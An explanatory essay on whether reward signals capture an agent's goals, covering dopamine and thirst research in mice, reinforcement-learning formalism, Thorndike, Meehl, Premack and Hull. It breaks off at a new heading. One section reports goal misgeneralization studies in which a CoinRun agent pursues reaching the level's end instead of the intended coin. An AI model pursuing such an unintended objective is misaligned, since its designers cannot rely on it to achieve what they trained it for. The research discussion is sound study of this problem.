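# Drive reduction, reinforcement and goals: whether a reward signal can capture what an agent is trying to achieve

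## What reward, reinforcement, drives and goals are

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a tendency to act in a certain way because of what followed the action. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about why the biscuit has this effect. Edward Thorndike thought the satisfaction that follows the action strengthens the tendency, while Clark Hull thought the cause was the reduction of a drive, an internal state such as hunger that a bodily need normally produces. Computer scientists later gave the idea a mathematical form. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future.

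The word "reward" has come to mean a thing such as a biscuit, the pleasure of eating it, a signal in the brain, and the purpose of the behaviour. We need to distinguish these meanings before asking whether a reward signal can capture what an agent is trying to achieve. An agent here is any animal, person or program that acts.

### A thirsty rat and a lever

Keep a rat without water overnight, then put it in a box with a lever that releases a drop of water at each press. At first the rat hits the lever by accident while exploring. After enough drops it presses steadily. An explanation of the pressing can appeal to five different things:

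- the need, which is the actual shortage of water in the rat's body, whether or not the rat senses it
- the drive, which is the thirst that the shortage normally produces
- the reward signal, which is the event in the brain that makes another press more likely
- the rat's goal, which is the outcome its pressing is organised to bring about
- the outcome that keeps the rat alive, which is water reaching its blood

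Reward, reinforcement, drives and goals occur together in ordinary life, so it rarely matters which one a person means. Laboratory experiments can separate them, though most of the evidence comes from mice.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a need, in Hull's tradition, as a deviation of the body from its set point, the value that regulation tends to restore. A drive links that need to motivation. For water, the link is partly known. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, neurons in two brain structures that lack the usual barrier between blood and brain sense how concentrated the blood is, and stimulating some of these neurons with light makes an animal drink at once. Hunger has its own neurons. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas,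 Berke and colleagues (2025) used a drug to switch these on in five well-fed mice, creating the drive without the need. The share of food trials that the mice completed correctly rose from about 22% to about 65%.

An animal can also have a need that it does not feel. Thirst normally ends tens of minutes before the water reaches the circulation (Ryan 2018, *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*), so for a while after drinking, the animal still needs water but no longer feels thirsty. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, extended this gap with sham drinking, in which the animal drinks but absorbs no water. Thirst still fell, and the thirst neurons stayed quiet for tens of minutes, in proportion to the amount drunk. Licking or swallowing alone did not have this effect; water had to pass through the mouth. The effect wore off with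 repeated sham drinking, which suggests that the feeling of relief is a learned prediction of the body's future state. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the drive simply reflects the body's current need.

The reward signal is distinct from the reward itself. In mammals, the leading candidate for this signal involves dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release. The same drop of water can produce different signals depending on thirst. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* describes a prominent, fast rise in dopamine when thirsty mice got water, and a much smaller rise when sated mice did. Mamaligas and colleagues found a similar pattern for tones that announced food or water. In thirsty mice, the water tone drew nearly twice the dopamine response of the food tone, while in hungry mice the food tone drew the larger response.

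Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found that part of the dopamine response to drinking does not track the body's need for water. They let thirsty mice drink water for five minutes while recording individual dopamine neurons. About 22% of the neurons fired in time with the licking. Roughly ten minutes after drinking began, when the water was already gone, 39% became active, at about the time water enters the blood. The team then offered a salty solution that inexperienced mice will drink although it dehydrates them. Neurons still responded during licking as before, but the later response did not occur.

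The later wave also produces learning. Grove and colleagues gave mice two flavours to lick, one paired with water delivered straight into the stomach and the other with saline. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with water, but they did not form this preference when the experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons only after drinking had ended. The result shows that the brain has at least two water-related signals, one quick and easy to fool, the other slow and much closer to what keeps the animal alive. It does not show that rehydration alone would keep the rat at its lever, since earlier attempts to make animals work for fluid delivered directly to the stomach had failed.

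### Three questions about the signal

Does the signal track the need? For the burst at the tongue the answer is "usually", and salty water is the exception.

An agent might pursue the reward signal, its cause, or something else. The rat might be pressing for the dopamine burst itself, water in the mouth, relief from thirst, hydration, or even the click of the dispenser. A signal can strengthen pressing without being what the rat presses for.

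The designer's objective is the outcome wanted by whoever set up the reward signal. In a lever-pressing experiment, the experimenter wants the rat to press the lever. Evolution, which shaped the rat's brain, has an objective only by analogy, something like surviving offspring. A programmer who writes a reward for a machine literally has an objective, but the machine may earn the reward without achieving that objective, or may learn to seek something that is neither the reward nor the objective.

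### A test for what an agent is trying to achieve

When wet taste and hydration always occur together, observation alone can't show which of them an animal is after. An experimenter has to separate the two candidate goals and see which one the animal's behaviour follows.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program mostly ignored it and went to the end of the level, dodging as skilfully as before. They call the reward the program was trained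 on its "intended objective" and the reward it now appeared to optimise its "behavioral objective".

A character that runs to the right will bump into plenty of coins by accident, so a raw success rate means little without a baseline. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The gap could easily come from better dodging. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, estimating how often a program would touch a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such a program would, so it is a little too strong to say that the agent ignores the coin.

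The test also compares only goals that somebody has thought to separate. Running to the end of the level fits both "go right" and "go to the tall wall", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first. In another of their tests, a program that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the program's own learning biases determined its choice.

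Finally, the behaviour has to be competent enough to have a goal at all. An agent that blunders into walls reveals nothing about what it is after. Langosco and colleagues make this exact by comparing two explanations of an observed course of behaviour $\tau$. On one, it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. On the other, it came from a "device", a policy that is not optimising anything:

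$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities, which measure how plausible each reward function or device was before anyone observed the behaviour. A popular choice makes $p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)$ proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so that an agent pursuing $R$ is much more likely to produce behaviour that scores well on $R$. If $p_{\rm agt}$ is the larger of the two on average, the behaviour is goal-directed. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate goal by multiplying its prior probability by the probability that an agent with that goal would behave as this one did, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A goal in this sense is inferred from behaviour with some degree of confidence, and the inference requires no view about what the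 agent feels.

What an agent or animal pursues can change with experience. When Shah and colleagues repeated the coin test in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later followed the coin anywhere. When the mice first encountered the salty solution, they drank about as much of it as they would water, so their drinking followed taste rather than hydration. But Grove and colleagues note that a single experience can be enough for an animal to avoid such a solution afterwards.

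### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The formal theory needs only a few terms, illustrated here with a rat that can press a lever for water. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as having the lever in view or hearing the dispenser click. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as pressing the lever. The *reward*, $r$, is a number the agent receives after each action, say 1 for a drop of water and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can be probabilistic (press 80% of the time, groom 20%).

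The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

$$G_t = R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2 R_{t+3}+\dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a drop at the next step counts in full, a drop one step later counts for 0.9, and one a step after that counts for 0.81. The *value function*, $V(s)$, is a learned estimate of the discounted total an agent will receive if it starts from state $s$ and follows its current policy.

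Reward and value are easy to confuse. Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, illustrates the difference with making coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it still has high value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

Haas also points to a difference in how rewards arise in machines and animals, which the notation hides. In machine learning, a researcher chooses the reward to specify what the program should achieve. No one assigns reward values to a rat's sensations, so something in the rat has to turn the sensation of water on its tongue into a reward. Writing "$r = 1$ for water" in a model of the rat therefore assumes an answer to the question of whether the signal tracks the need.

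### One update with numbers

Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate of value against the next one, so an agent learns more quickly than it would by waiting for the final outcome. Haas illustrates this with a weather forecasting example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Suppose the chance of rain on Saturday looks like 90% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday. The forecaster can lower Monday's estimate on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday.

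The size of the correction depends on an error, $\delta$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\delta$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$, the step size, sets how far to move the estimate. Suppose the rat's current value for "lever in view" is 0.2 and its value for "click" is 0.8, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The rat presses and hears the click. No water has come yet, so $r = 0$, and

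$$\delta = 0 + 0.9\times 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.52$$

The value of "lever in view" rises to $0.2 + 0.5\times 0.52 = 0.46$, more than double what it was, although this step delivered no water. The click caused the increase by acting as a secondary reinforcer, an event that has gained its power to reinforce by association with something else. An agent whose policy favours actions leading to high-value states will now press the lever more readily.

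A moment later the water arrives and the trial ends, so $r = 1$ and the next value is 0. The error is $1 + 0 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and the value of "click" goes up to 0.9. After many more trials, this value approaches 1 and the error at the water approaches zero. The rat stops learning from the drop, although it is as thirsty as ever and still drinks it. Haas reports that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows this error, with the neurons responding when things turn out better or worse than expected. If so, a dopamine burst is closer to $\delta$ than to $r$, and it would be a mistake to read its size as a measure of how much the animal wants or enjoys the water.

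### Two demands on reward

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that theorists expect reward to play two roles. It has to supply update signals, so it should be simple enough to correspond to signals an animal is born with. It also has to be what the agent optimises for, the thing of basic value that the agent tries to achieve in expectation. He calls the difficulty of finding anything in us that plays both roles "the puzzle of reward", and he answers it by assigning the roles to different things.

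In the rat's case, teaching and serving as a target call for different signals. The burst at the tongue is well suited to teaching because it is fast and arrives soon after the press. It is a poor target because a rat that aimed for it would treat filling its stomach with brine as a success. Hydration is a much better target, but it comes ten minutes later, after the rat has done many other things that might have caused it.

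In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, one number, $r$, both drives the updates and defines what the agent ought to maximise, so these two roles cannot conflict. But a trained agent does not necessarily aim at the target that $r$ defines. In the original CoinRun training, every update traced back to the coin, yet the trained agent ran for the end of the level.

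## Thorndike's law of effect and the meaning of "satisfying"

Edward Thorndike ran the experiments behind the law of effect, the rule that satisfaction strengthens the actions it follows, at Columbia University. Most evidence about animal minds at the time was anecdotal, and he thought people chose their anecdotes badly. He complained that people tell stories about a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers but don't report the hundreds that get lost. His 1898 monograph, reprinted with later chapters in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911), replaced these stories with timed measurements that others could repeat.

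### Cats in puzzle boxes

Thorndike shut a hungry young cat in a small barred box and left food outside, where the cat could see it. The cat could open the door with a simple act. In box A, a string ran from the bolt over a pulley to a wire loop inside the box, so the cat could free itself by clawing the loop, biting it or rubbing against it. Thorndike timed each escape and repeated the trial until the cat got out promptly every time.

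A cat new to the box squeezed at gaps, bit the bars and clawed whatever it could reach, for as long as eight or ten minutes, until it happened to catch the loop that opened the door. Cat 12 needed 160 seconds for its first escape from box A. Its next four escapes took 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and the last five of its 24 trials took 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7. In Thorndike's account, the pleasure of success "stamps in" the impulse that led to it, and the impulses that achieve nothing gradually die out.

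Thorndike directed this account against writers such as George Romanes, who had described cats opening doors by the thumb latch. Romanes supposed that the cats watched people do it and then reasoned, "If a hand can do it, why not a paw?" Thorndike put eight cats in a box with a thumb latch. All eight pressed the latch down while scrambling to get out. Six happened to push the door at the same time, which kept the latch from dropping back, and five of those got out. Three of those five learned the trick, although none of the cats had shown any sign of studying the door first.

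Thorndike thought the learning curves proved that the cats had not reasoned their way out. A cat that worked out what the latch did should escape at once on every later trial, so its times should fall suddenly and stay low. He allowed that a very simple act might become perfect after one success without any reasoning, but he found no such sudden drop among scores of records for the harder boxes. He wrote that the gradual slope represents "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain".

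The gradual learning curves are weaker evidence against reasoning than Thorndike believed. In one of his boxes the string ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, so even a cat that understood strings would have had nothing to reason about. A cat might also grasp that the loop matters and still need practice to claw it neatly, which would produce a gradual curve too. The cats' failures are stronger evidence. Cats 1 and 6 got out of the thumb-latch box several times and then began to fail, which is hard to explain if they had ever understood the latch. Thorndike also found that animals didn't learn to escape by watching others, and that moving a cat's paw through the right motion didn't teach the cat to escape either.

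### The laws of effect and exercise

By 1911 Thorndike had turned these results into two laws. Under the law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, and the animal is more likely to make them when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. Under the law of exercise, repetition also strengthens a connection, in proportion to how often, how vigorously and how long the animal has made the response.

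In Thorndike's law, satisfaction strengthens a connection between a situation and a response, such as between the sight of the box's interior and clawing at the loop. The fish outside is not part of that connection. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, thinks psychologists and their students often miss this point. Satisfaction acts as a catalyst, helping to form the connection without becoming part of it. On this view, the cat never comes to expect fish. Hearst says that, loosely speaking, it comes to "feel like" making a certain movement in a certain place. Policy-gradient training, a modern method for AI systems, similarly makes actions that led to high reward more probable without having to store the reward in the policy.

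Thorndike meant this strictly. He rejected the idea that being in difficulty tends, in itself, to make an animal do what would end the difficulty. He held that the difficulty is only a stimulus, and that relief is only "a premium to the connection" that happened to bring it. He also thought that an idea leads to an act only if earlier training has connected the two. Thinking of a sneeze doesn't make anyone sneeze, and a child may willingly think about getting up while staying in bed.

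How much satisfaction strengthens a response also depends on several other conditions. One is how soon the satisfaction follows the response. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He expected a cat to learn the first box fastest and almost certainly never to learn the last. Another condition is attention. A cat that nudges the button with its nose while mainly trying to claw through a gap will learn less from its success than a cat that is attending to what its nose is doing. He had seen something like this in the puzzle boxes, where cats learned to claw down the loop more easily than to turn a button, because they usually turned the button by accident while scrambling at something else. He also thought that some responses connect with a situation more readily than others, though he found this hard to illustrate.

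Critics objected that the cat has finished clawing by the time it gets the fish, so the satisfaction seems to work backwards in time. According to Postman's *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (1947), Thorndike answered that some physical trace of the connection outlasts the act and that the satisfaction strengthens this trace. This was a guess about the nervous system, but it explains why a long delay before the reward would prevent learning.

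Two parts of the 1911 statement did badly in later tests. Forlano, in *The influence of increase and decrease of the amount of reward*, describes experiments in which people picked translations of Spanish words and earned money for each right choice. Raising the payment to 0.4 cent improved learning, but raising it to 0.8 cent brought no further gain. So a bigger reward is not always a stronger reinforcer. The law of effect could still hold if 0.8 cent satisfied people no more than 0.4 cent did, but nobody had measured their satisfaction. The law of exercise was undermined by Thorndike's own work. As Hearst recounts, he had blindfolded volunteers draw hundreds of four-inch lines without telling them how they were doing. The lengths they drew most often did not become more frequent with practice. Volunteers who heard the actual length after each attempt improved. Thorndike concluded that repetition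 matters mainly because it gives the law of effect a chance to operate.

### What counts as satisfying

Thorndike defined satisfaction by what the animal does. A satisfying state of affairs, or satisfier, is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve. A discomforting state, or annoyer, is one that it commonly avoids and abandons. An observer can apply these definitions without knowing what the animal feels, but has to watch the animal, because Thorndike saw no other sure way to find out what satisfies it in a given condition.

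Thorndike's examples include food when hungry, company when lonely and sleep when tired, all of which are good for the animal. He noted that this is only a rough rule. Excitement, overeating and drunkenness are "very potent satisfiers" of human beings. Many things that are useful in moderation still satisfy long after they stop being useful, and some very useful things don't satisfy at all, such as quinine during a fever or exercise when freezing. So in 1911 Thorndike already held that what strengthens behaviour tracks an animal's needs often enough for the species to survive, but can fail badly for an individual with access to alcohol or morphine.

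Thorndike also offered an explanation for the mismatch. He supposed that learning consists of changes in the synapses, the junctions between neurones (nerve cells). Each neurone keeps the close junctions that accompany conditions favourable to its own life processes, such as taking in food and getting rid of waste, and weakens those that accompany harmful conditions. "The learning of an animal is an instinct of its neurones," he wrote. On this account, what we call the cat's satisfaction is whatever suits the relevant neurones at the time, and the cat's welfare plays no part in the process.

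Learning therefore benefits the whole animal only to the extent that its body is organised so that what is good for the animal suits its neurones and what is bad for it does not. Thorndike explained morphine addiction by saying that the drug does the neurones no immediate harm. The mice that drank dehydrating salt water in Grove and colleagues' experiment fit the general pattern, but not Thorndike's mechanism.

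Thorndike called the hypothesis provisional, and Postman dismisses physiological explanations of this kind as speculation far removed from any possible test. There is little reason to accept the biology of feeding and waste disposal in single neurones as a theory of pleasure, but the structure of the argument doesn't depend on it. A learning process responds to some local condition, and another part of the system has to make that condition agree with what the animal needs. If the two don't agree, the animal will learn harmful behaviour just as efficiently.

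### The truncated law

Thorndike's original law was symmetrical, with satisfaction strengthening connections and annoyance weakening them. Around 1930 he returned to experiments on learning and decided that the half about annoyance was wrong. He concluded that rewarding a connection always strengthened it substantially, while punishing it "weakened it little or not at all" (quoted in Church, 1963, *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*). The law without its claim about annoyance is known as the truncated law of effect.

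Part of the evidence came from chicks. Hearst describes a typical study in which a chick chose among three alleys. One led to a large compartment with grain and other chicks, where it could stay for a minute. The other two each led to 30 seconds of confinement in a small space. The food and company made a chick more likely to repeat its choice, while the confinement seemed to have little effect.

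This is a poor comparison, because half a minute alone is a mild punishment and there is no reason to think it was as annoying as the large compartment was pleasant. The scoring made the comparison worse. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the trials, remembered that chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley just after a punishment. The experimenters recorded these refusals as non-responses and didn't count them, although they were probably an effect of the punishment.

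Most of the experiments used people. Lahey and Verplanck's *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning* describes the best-known one. Volunteers worked through 200 Spanish words, each with five possible English translations, heard "right" or "wrong" after every choice, and went through the list again on later days. Thorndike reasoned that people would repeat a choice with no consequences 20% of the time by chance. They repeated choices that had earned a "wrong" at about that rate, so he concluded that "wrong" had no effect.

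The conclusion depends entirely on the 20% baseline. People have favourite answers, so without feedback they might repeat a guess far more often than chance. J. W. Tilton checked this by testing volunteers who heard neither "right" nor "wrong". They repeated themselves slightly more than chance would predict, and compared with their rate, one "wrong" cut repetition on the next trial by about 11%. In 1970, Lahey and Verplanck ran a similar test with 48 students and lists of 15 or 50 German words. Choices called "wrong" again recurred close to 20% of the time, as Thorndike had found, but students who heard nothing repeated their choices much more often, by 26 to 55 percentage points across the four versions of the experiment.

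So "wrong" had a large effect after all. But students also repeated a choice less often after hearing "right" than after hearing nothing. Silence is probably not a neutral baseline, since that would make "right" a punishment too, which seems absurd. More likely, a student who hears nothing sees no reason to change an answer. Postman had suggested that "wrong" might just be a signal to swap one arbitrary guess for another. Someone who picks at random among all five words will land on the old one 20% of the time, the same figure that Thorndike took as proof of no effect. The experiment may therefore reveal more about how people use information than about whether annoyance weakens a bond.

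Stronger punishments gave different results. Solomon (1964) notes that changing only the intensity of a punishment can produce anything from suppression that soon wears off to complete suppression with no recovery. Church's review of the evidence found that a painful stimulus suppresses a response more when it depends on that response than when it occurs regardless of what the animal does. He also found cases in which punishment made the response more frequent. One reason may be that pain makes an animal move in a particular way. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie gave the example of training a dog to jump through a hoop, where the effect of a punishment depends on whether it is applied to the dog's front or rear. Punishment is less predictable than reward, but Thorndike's later claim that it hardly works at all was wrong.

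### Whether the law is circular

In his experiments with words, Thorndike assumed that hearing "right" is satisfying and hearing "wrong" is annoying. Postman complains that Thorndike made no serious attempt to establish this separately from the learning it was supposed to explain. If a cat claws the loop more and more often, the law attributes this to the satisfying result. But the explanation is empty if the only evidence that the result was satisfying is that the cat claws more often. Postman gives the critics' parody of the law, "The animal does what it does because it does it", and adds that it is probably not entirely fair.

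Postman thought the later versions of the law had made the problem worse. Thorndike had come to describe reinforcement as an "O.K. reaction", an unknown response of the neurones that confirms whatever connection it acts on, including wrong and useless ones. This reaction had no measurable properties, and the conditions for it were so broad that they covered nearly every situation. A psychologist could identify it only after the learning had happened. Postman proposed stating explicitly what satisfaction consists of and then measuring that. The leading candidate was Hull's theory that reinforcement is the reduction of a drive.

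The original definition of a satisfier has a better defence. Ernest Hilgard, another psychologist, pointed out in 1948 that it concerns seeking and avoiding, whereas the law concerns the strengthening of earlier responses. A researcher can see that a rat eats seeds whenever it comes across them, and then predict that seeds will strengthen lever-pressing, which might turn out to be false. But pressing a lever is itself a way of attaining seeds, so counting it as evidence that seeds satisfy would make the reasoning circular again.

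Psychologists have used the same approach for annoyers, treating a stimulus as unpleasant if animals will work to escape it and then testing whether it also punishes. Church warns that the two tests may give different results. Experimenters have punished pigeons with shocks lasting less than a tenth of a second, which is probably too brief for a pigeon to learn to escape.

Three years after Postman's review, Meehl, in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, argued that the law isn't circular even if we define a reinforcer by its power to strengthen behaviour. He imagines a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat eventually turns right nearly every time. Turning right twists its body to the right and brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also leads to a box with knots in the wood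 and to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter, and that they matter much more when the rat has gone a long time without food.

So far the Martian knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. Next it tries the seeds with other actions, such as pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles, and finds that they strengthen all of these. Meehl calls a reinforcer that works this generally "trans-situational". His Weak Law of Effect is the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational. His Strong Law adds that every learned increase in a response requires such a reinforcer.

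Both laws could be false. "He learns because he was reinforced" now means that the learning followed an event that strengthens many other responses in this species, and would not have occurred without that event. Meehl compares this to saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring on it. We know about springs from other cases, so the explanation has content, even if it isn't very deep. Physicists similarly define a force as whatever accelerates a mass, but they still had to discover that a wire carrying a current exerts a force on a compass needle.

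The reply rebuts the charge that the law is a tautology. It also fits how experimenters work. When a hungry rat rewarded with food fails to learn, they check the apparatus and the task long before they doubt that food is a reinforcer.

It is less successful in setting clear limits on the law. The Weak Law covers only "learnable" responses, and even some of those are exceptions. Meehl admits that a starving cat would almost certainly never learn to earn its food by carrying liver to a box across a room, although cats can learn to carry things. He attributes this to a competing response, eating the liver. That is surely correct here, but if an experimenter can propose a competing response after every failure, nothing will ever count against the law. Meehl guards against this by requiring that someone be able to specify the competing response and show that it is strong.

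The Strong Law is even harder to test. In some experiments, rats explore a maze without food, then find food there, and their errors drop sharply, so they seem to have learned the maze without reinforcement. But Meehl notes that the drop comes after a reinforcement, and that it would be difficult to design an experiment to refute the law as long as it is stated without amounts or times.

Meehl also accepts that his laws don't identify reinforcers in advance. They gave no reason to expect that the click of an empty food dispenser would reinforce rats that had never had a chance to associate the click with food, but a colleague had told him that in one apparatus it seemed to. Meehl suggests that a rat in a dull box may like to make something happen.

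### Premack's principle and response deprivation

David Premack proposed a way of predicting reinforcers before any training. The experimenter gives an animal free access to two activities and measures how much time it spends on each. According to Premack, the chance to do the more frequent activity will reinforce the less frequent one. On this view, the reinforcer is eating rather than food, and reinforcement is a relation between two activities, so the same activity can reinforce one activity but not another.

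Premack reversed the relation between reward and work in the same rats. By changing their access to water and to a running wheel, he controlled whether they spent more time drinking or running. The rats ran more in order to drink when drinking was the more frequent activity, and drank more in order to run when running was. The ordinary idea that water is the reward and running is the work fits only the first case.

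*The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a textbook chapter, classes Premack's theory as "contextual" because it holds that the same event can reinforce in one situation and fail in another, which conflicts with the trans-situational view. Meehl could reply that running is a reinforcer for rats that have had no wheel, since he already ties every reinforcer to a schedule, such as 23 hours without food.

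William Timberlake and James Allison made a change that is harder for him to absorb. In their account even the less frequent activity can reinforce the more frequent one, provided that the terms of the deal hold the animal below the amount it would freely choose. Let $O_I$ be the time the animal freely spends on the activity it will have to perform, and $O_C$ the time it freely spends on the activity it will earn. The schedule demands an amount $I$ of the first for every amount $C$ of the second. Reinforcement should occur when

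$$\frac{I}{C} > \frac{O_I}{O_C}$$

Suppose a rat that can run and drink freely spends 300 seconds of a session running and 60 seconds drinking, so the ratio on the right is 5. An experimenter then requires 10 seconds of running for each second of drinking. If the rat runs for its usual 300 seconds, it earns only 30 seconds of drinking, half of what it would choose. Timberlake and Allison would expect it to run more, but Premack would not, because drinking is the less frequent activity. If the experimenter requires only 4 seconds of running per second of drinking, the rat earns 75 seconds of drinking by running for its usual 300. That is more than the 60 it would choose, so Timberlake and Allison would expect no increase in running.

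The two deals differ only in how much the rat must run for a given amount of water. The rat's upbringing, thirst and diet are the same under both, as are the water and the wheel. If the prediction holds, water's power to reinforce cannot be a fixed property, even for a thirsty rat. The account is also not circular, because the experimenter can work out the prediction from the rat's free behaviour before it has learned anything.

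### What the cat was after

An experimenter with a good non-circular law can predict which of an animal's actions will become more frequent, and under what conditions. Thorndike's law doesn't determine the animal's goal, however, because it describes a connection from a situation to a movement that doesn't include an outcome.

A cat that escaped a puzzle box got both fish and freedom. Thorndike noticed that his cats paid little attention to the food and seemed mainly to want to get out, while dogs in similar boxes stayed at the front and tried to reach the food. Either outcome would count as a satisfier. A cat that wanted fish, a cat that wanted freedom and a cat that had just formed a habit of clawing at loops could all have produced the same learning curve. Measuring how long a cat freely eats or roams wouldn't distinguish these cases, because it would show how much of each the cat chooses,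 not why it claws the loop.

One of Thorndike's own observations is hard to explain as a bare connection between a situation and a movement. He opened one box by hand whenever the cat inside licked itself. The cats learned to lick as soon as he put them in, but over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out. If he then kept the door shut, the cat did not immediately lick again, whereas a cat that pressed a thumb latch without getting the door open immediately tried again. Both cats had learned a movement that led to escape, and both still saw the inside of the same closed box. If that sight alone drove the movement, both should have repeated it. Thorndike wrote that he did not know why they differed.

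## Hull's theory that reinforcement is drive reduction

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, had an explanation for the shrinking lick. Thorndike had made some cats scratch themselves to get out of the box, and their scratches shrank in the same way. Hull, in *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), pointed out that an ordinary scratch has to be long and firm enough to work. In the box, a scratch worked only because Thorndike saw it and opened the door, and he could see a small movement as easily as a large one. This explains why a slight movement was enough, but not why the cat that licked didn't try again when the door stayed shut.

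Around 1930, Hull decided that psychology was a natural science, that a moderate number of ordinary equations could express its primary laws, and that everything individuals and groups do would follow from those laws. *Clark Leonard Hull* (Beach, 1959) takes this from Hull's autobiography, where Hull also called geometry "the most important event of my intellectual life".

### Purpose as a theorem

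Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, began with a dispute about purpose. The psychologist Albert Weiss had compared purposive behaviour to a raindrop travelling to the sea. The physicist Arthur Eddington had denied that anyone could derive a morally responsible human being from electrons. Hull complained that neither had derived anything. He thought a theory of purpose should start from postulates that don't mention purpose, and prove from them that animals will behave purposively.

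Hull's own attempt had eighteen definitions, six postulates and thirteen theorems. He defined words such as "correct" purely in terms of behaviour. A correct reaction is one that results in reinforcement, and an incorrect one results in extinction, the weakening of a response that is no longer reinforced.

We can apply Hull's account of trial and error to one of Thorndike's cats. Suppose the box strongly evokes biting the bars and weakly evokes clawing the loop. The cat bites first. Biting achieves nothing, so it weakens slightly, but it is still the stronger response, so the cat bites again. After enough failures, biting is weaker than clawing, and the cat switches to the loop although nothing in the box has changed. The door opens, which strengthens clawing. Biting may recover for a while, but it permanently loses some strength in every round, and eventually the cat claws the loop every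 time. Hull noted that many people had thought such behaviour impossible without consciousness.

He also derived an untested prediction that an animal may give up even though the correct response is in its repertoire. Extinction of one response partly weakens others, so a weak but correct response may drop below the level needed for action while the animal is still making errors.

Hull suggested in a footnote that someone could settle the dispute by building an inorganic machine that obeyed the six postulates. If his logic was sound, the machine would have to show the same adaptive behaviour. He and others had already built simple devices that imitated conditioning. Cordeschi, in *The Discovery of the Artificial*, treats this "robot approach" as an early step towards artificial intelligence that preceded cybernetics.

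Hull's 1937 system still had Thorndike's problem. Hull defined a reinforcing state of affairs by its power to strengthen connections, and left which states have that power to be determined by experiment.

### From a need to a habit

Drive reduction was Hull's solution. According to the encyclopedia article *Hull, Clark L*, he proposed it because he recognised that his theory might be circular without an independent definition of reinforcement. For a rat that has gone a day without food, the chain runs as follows:

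1. The rat's body is short of food. This is the need.
2. The need produces a drive, hunger, which makes the rat readier to act on all its habits.
3. The drive comes with a drive stimulus, a characteristic internal stimulation such as hunger pangs.
4. The rat acts. Hull assumed that animals are born with responses to each drive that are more likely to end the need than random movements would be.
5. One of these acts leads to food, and the hunger falls.
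6. The fall strengthens the connection between the act and the stimuli that were present just before it, including the hunger pangs.

In Hull's theory, a drive supplies energy but no direction. Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, explains that Hull thought a need releases substances into the blood, which excite every habit because blood reaches the nerve structures of all of them. Direction comes from the drive stimulus, such as hunger pangs or a dry mouth. A rat can learn to turn right in a maze when hungry and left when thirsty because different responses can become attached to these different stimuli.

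Hull's definition makes the law of effect testable, because an experimenter can predict before any training that food will reinforce a rat that hasn't eaten for a day but not one that has just had a large meal. But the definition is less physiological than it looks. Hull couldn't observe a drive directly, so he tied it to things he could measure, such as hours without food and the vigour of a response. He could only guess how one pellet affects hunger in the second after a rat swallows it.

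### Reduced need or reduced stimulation

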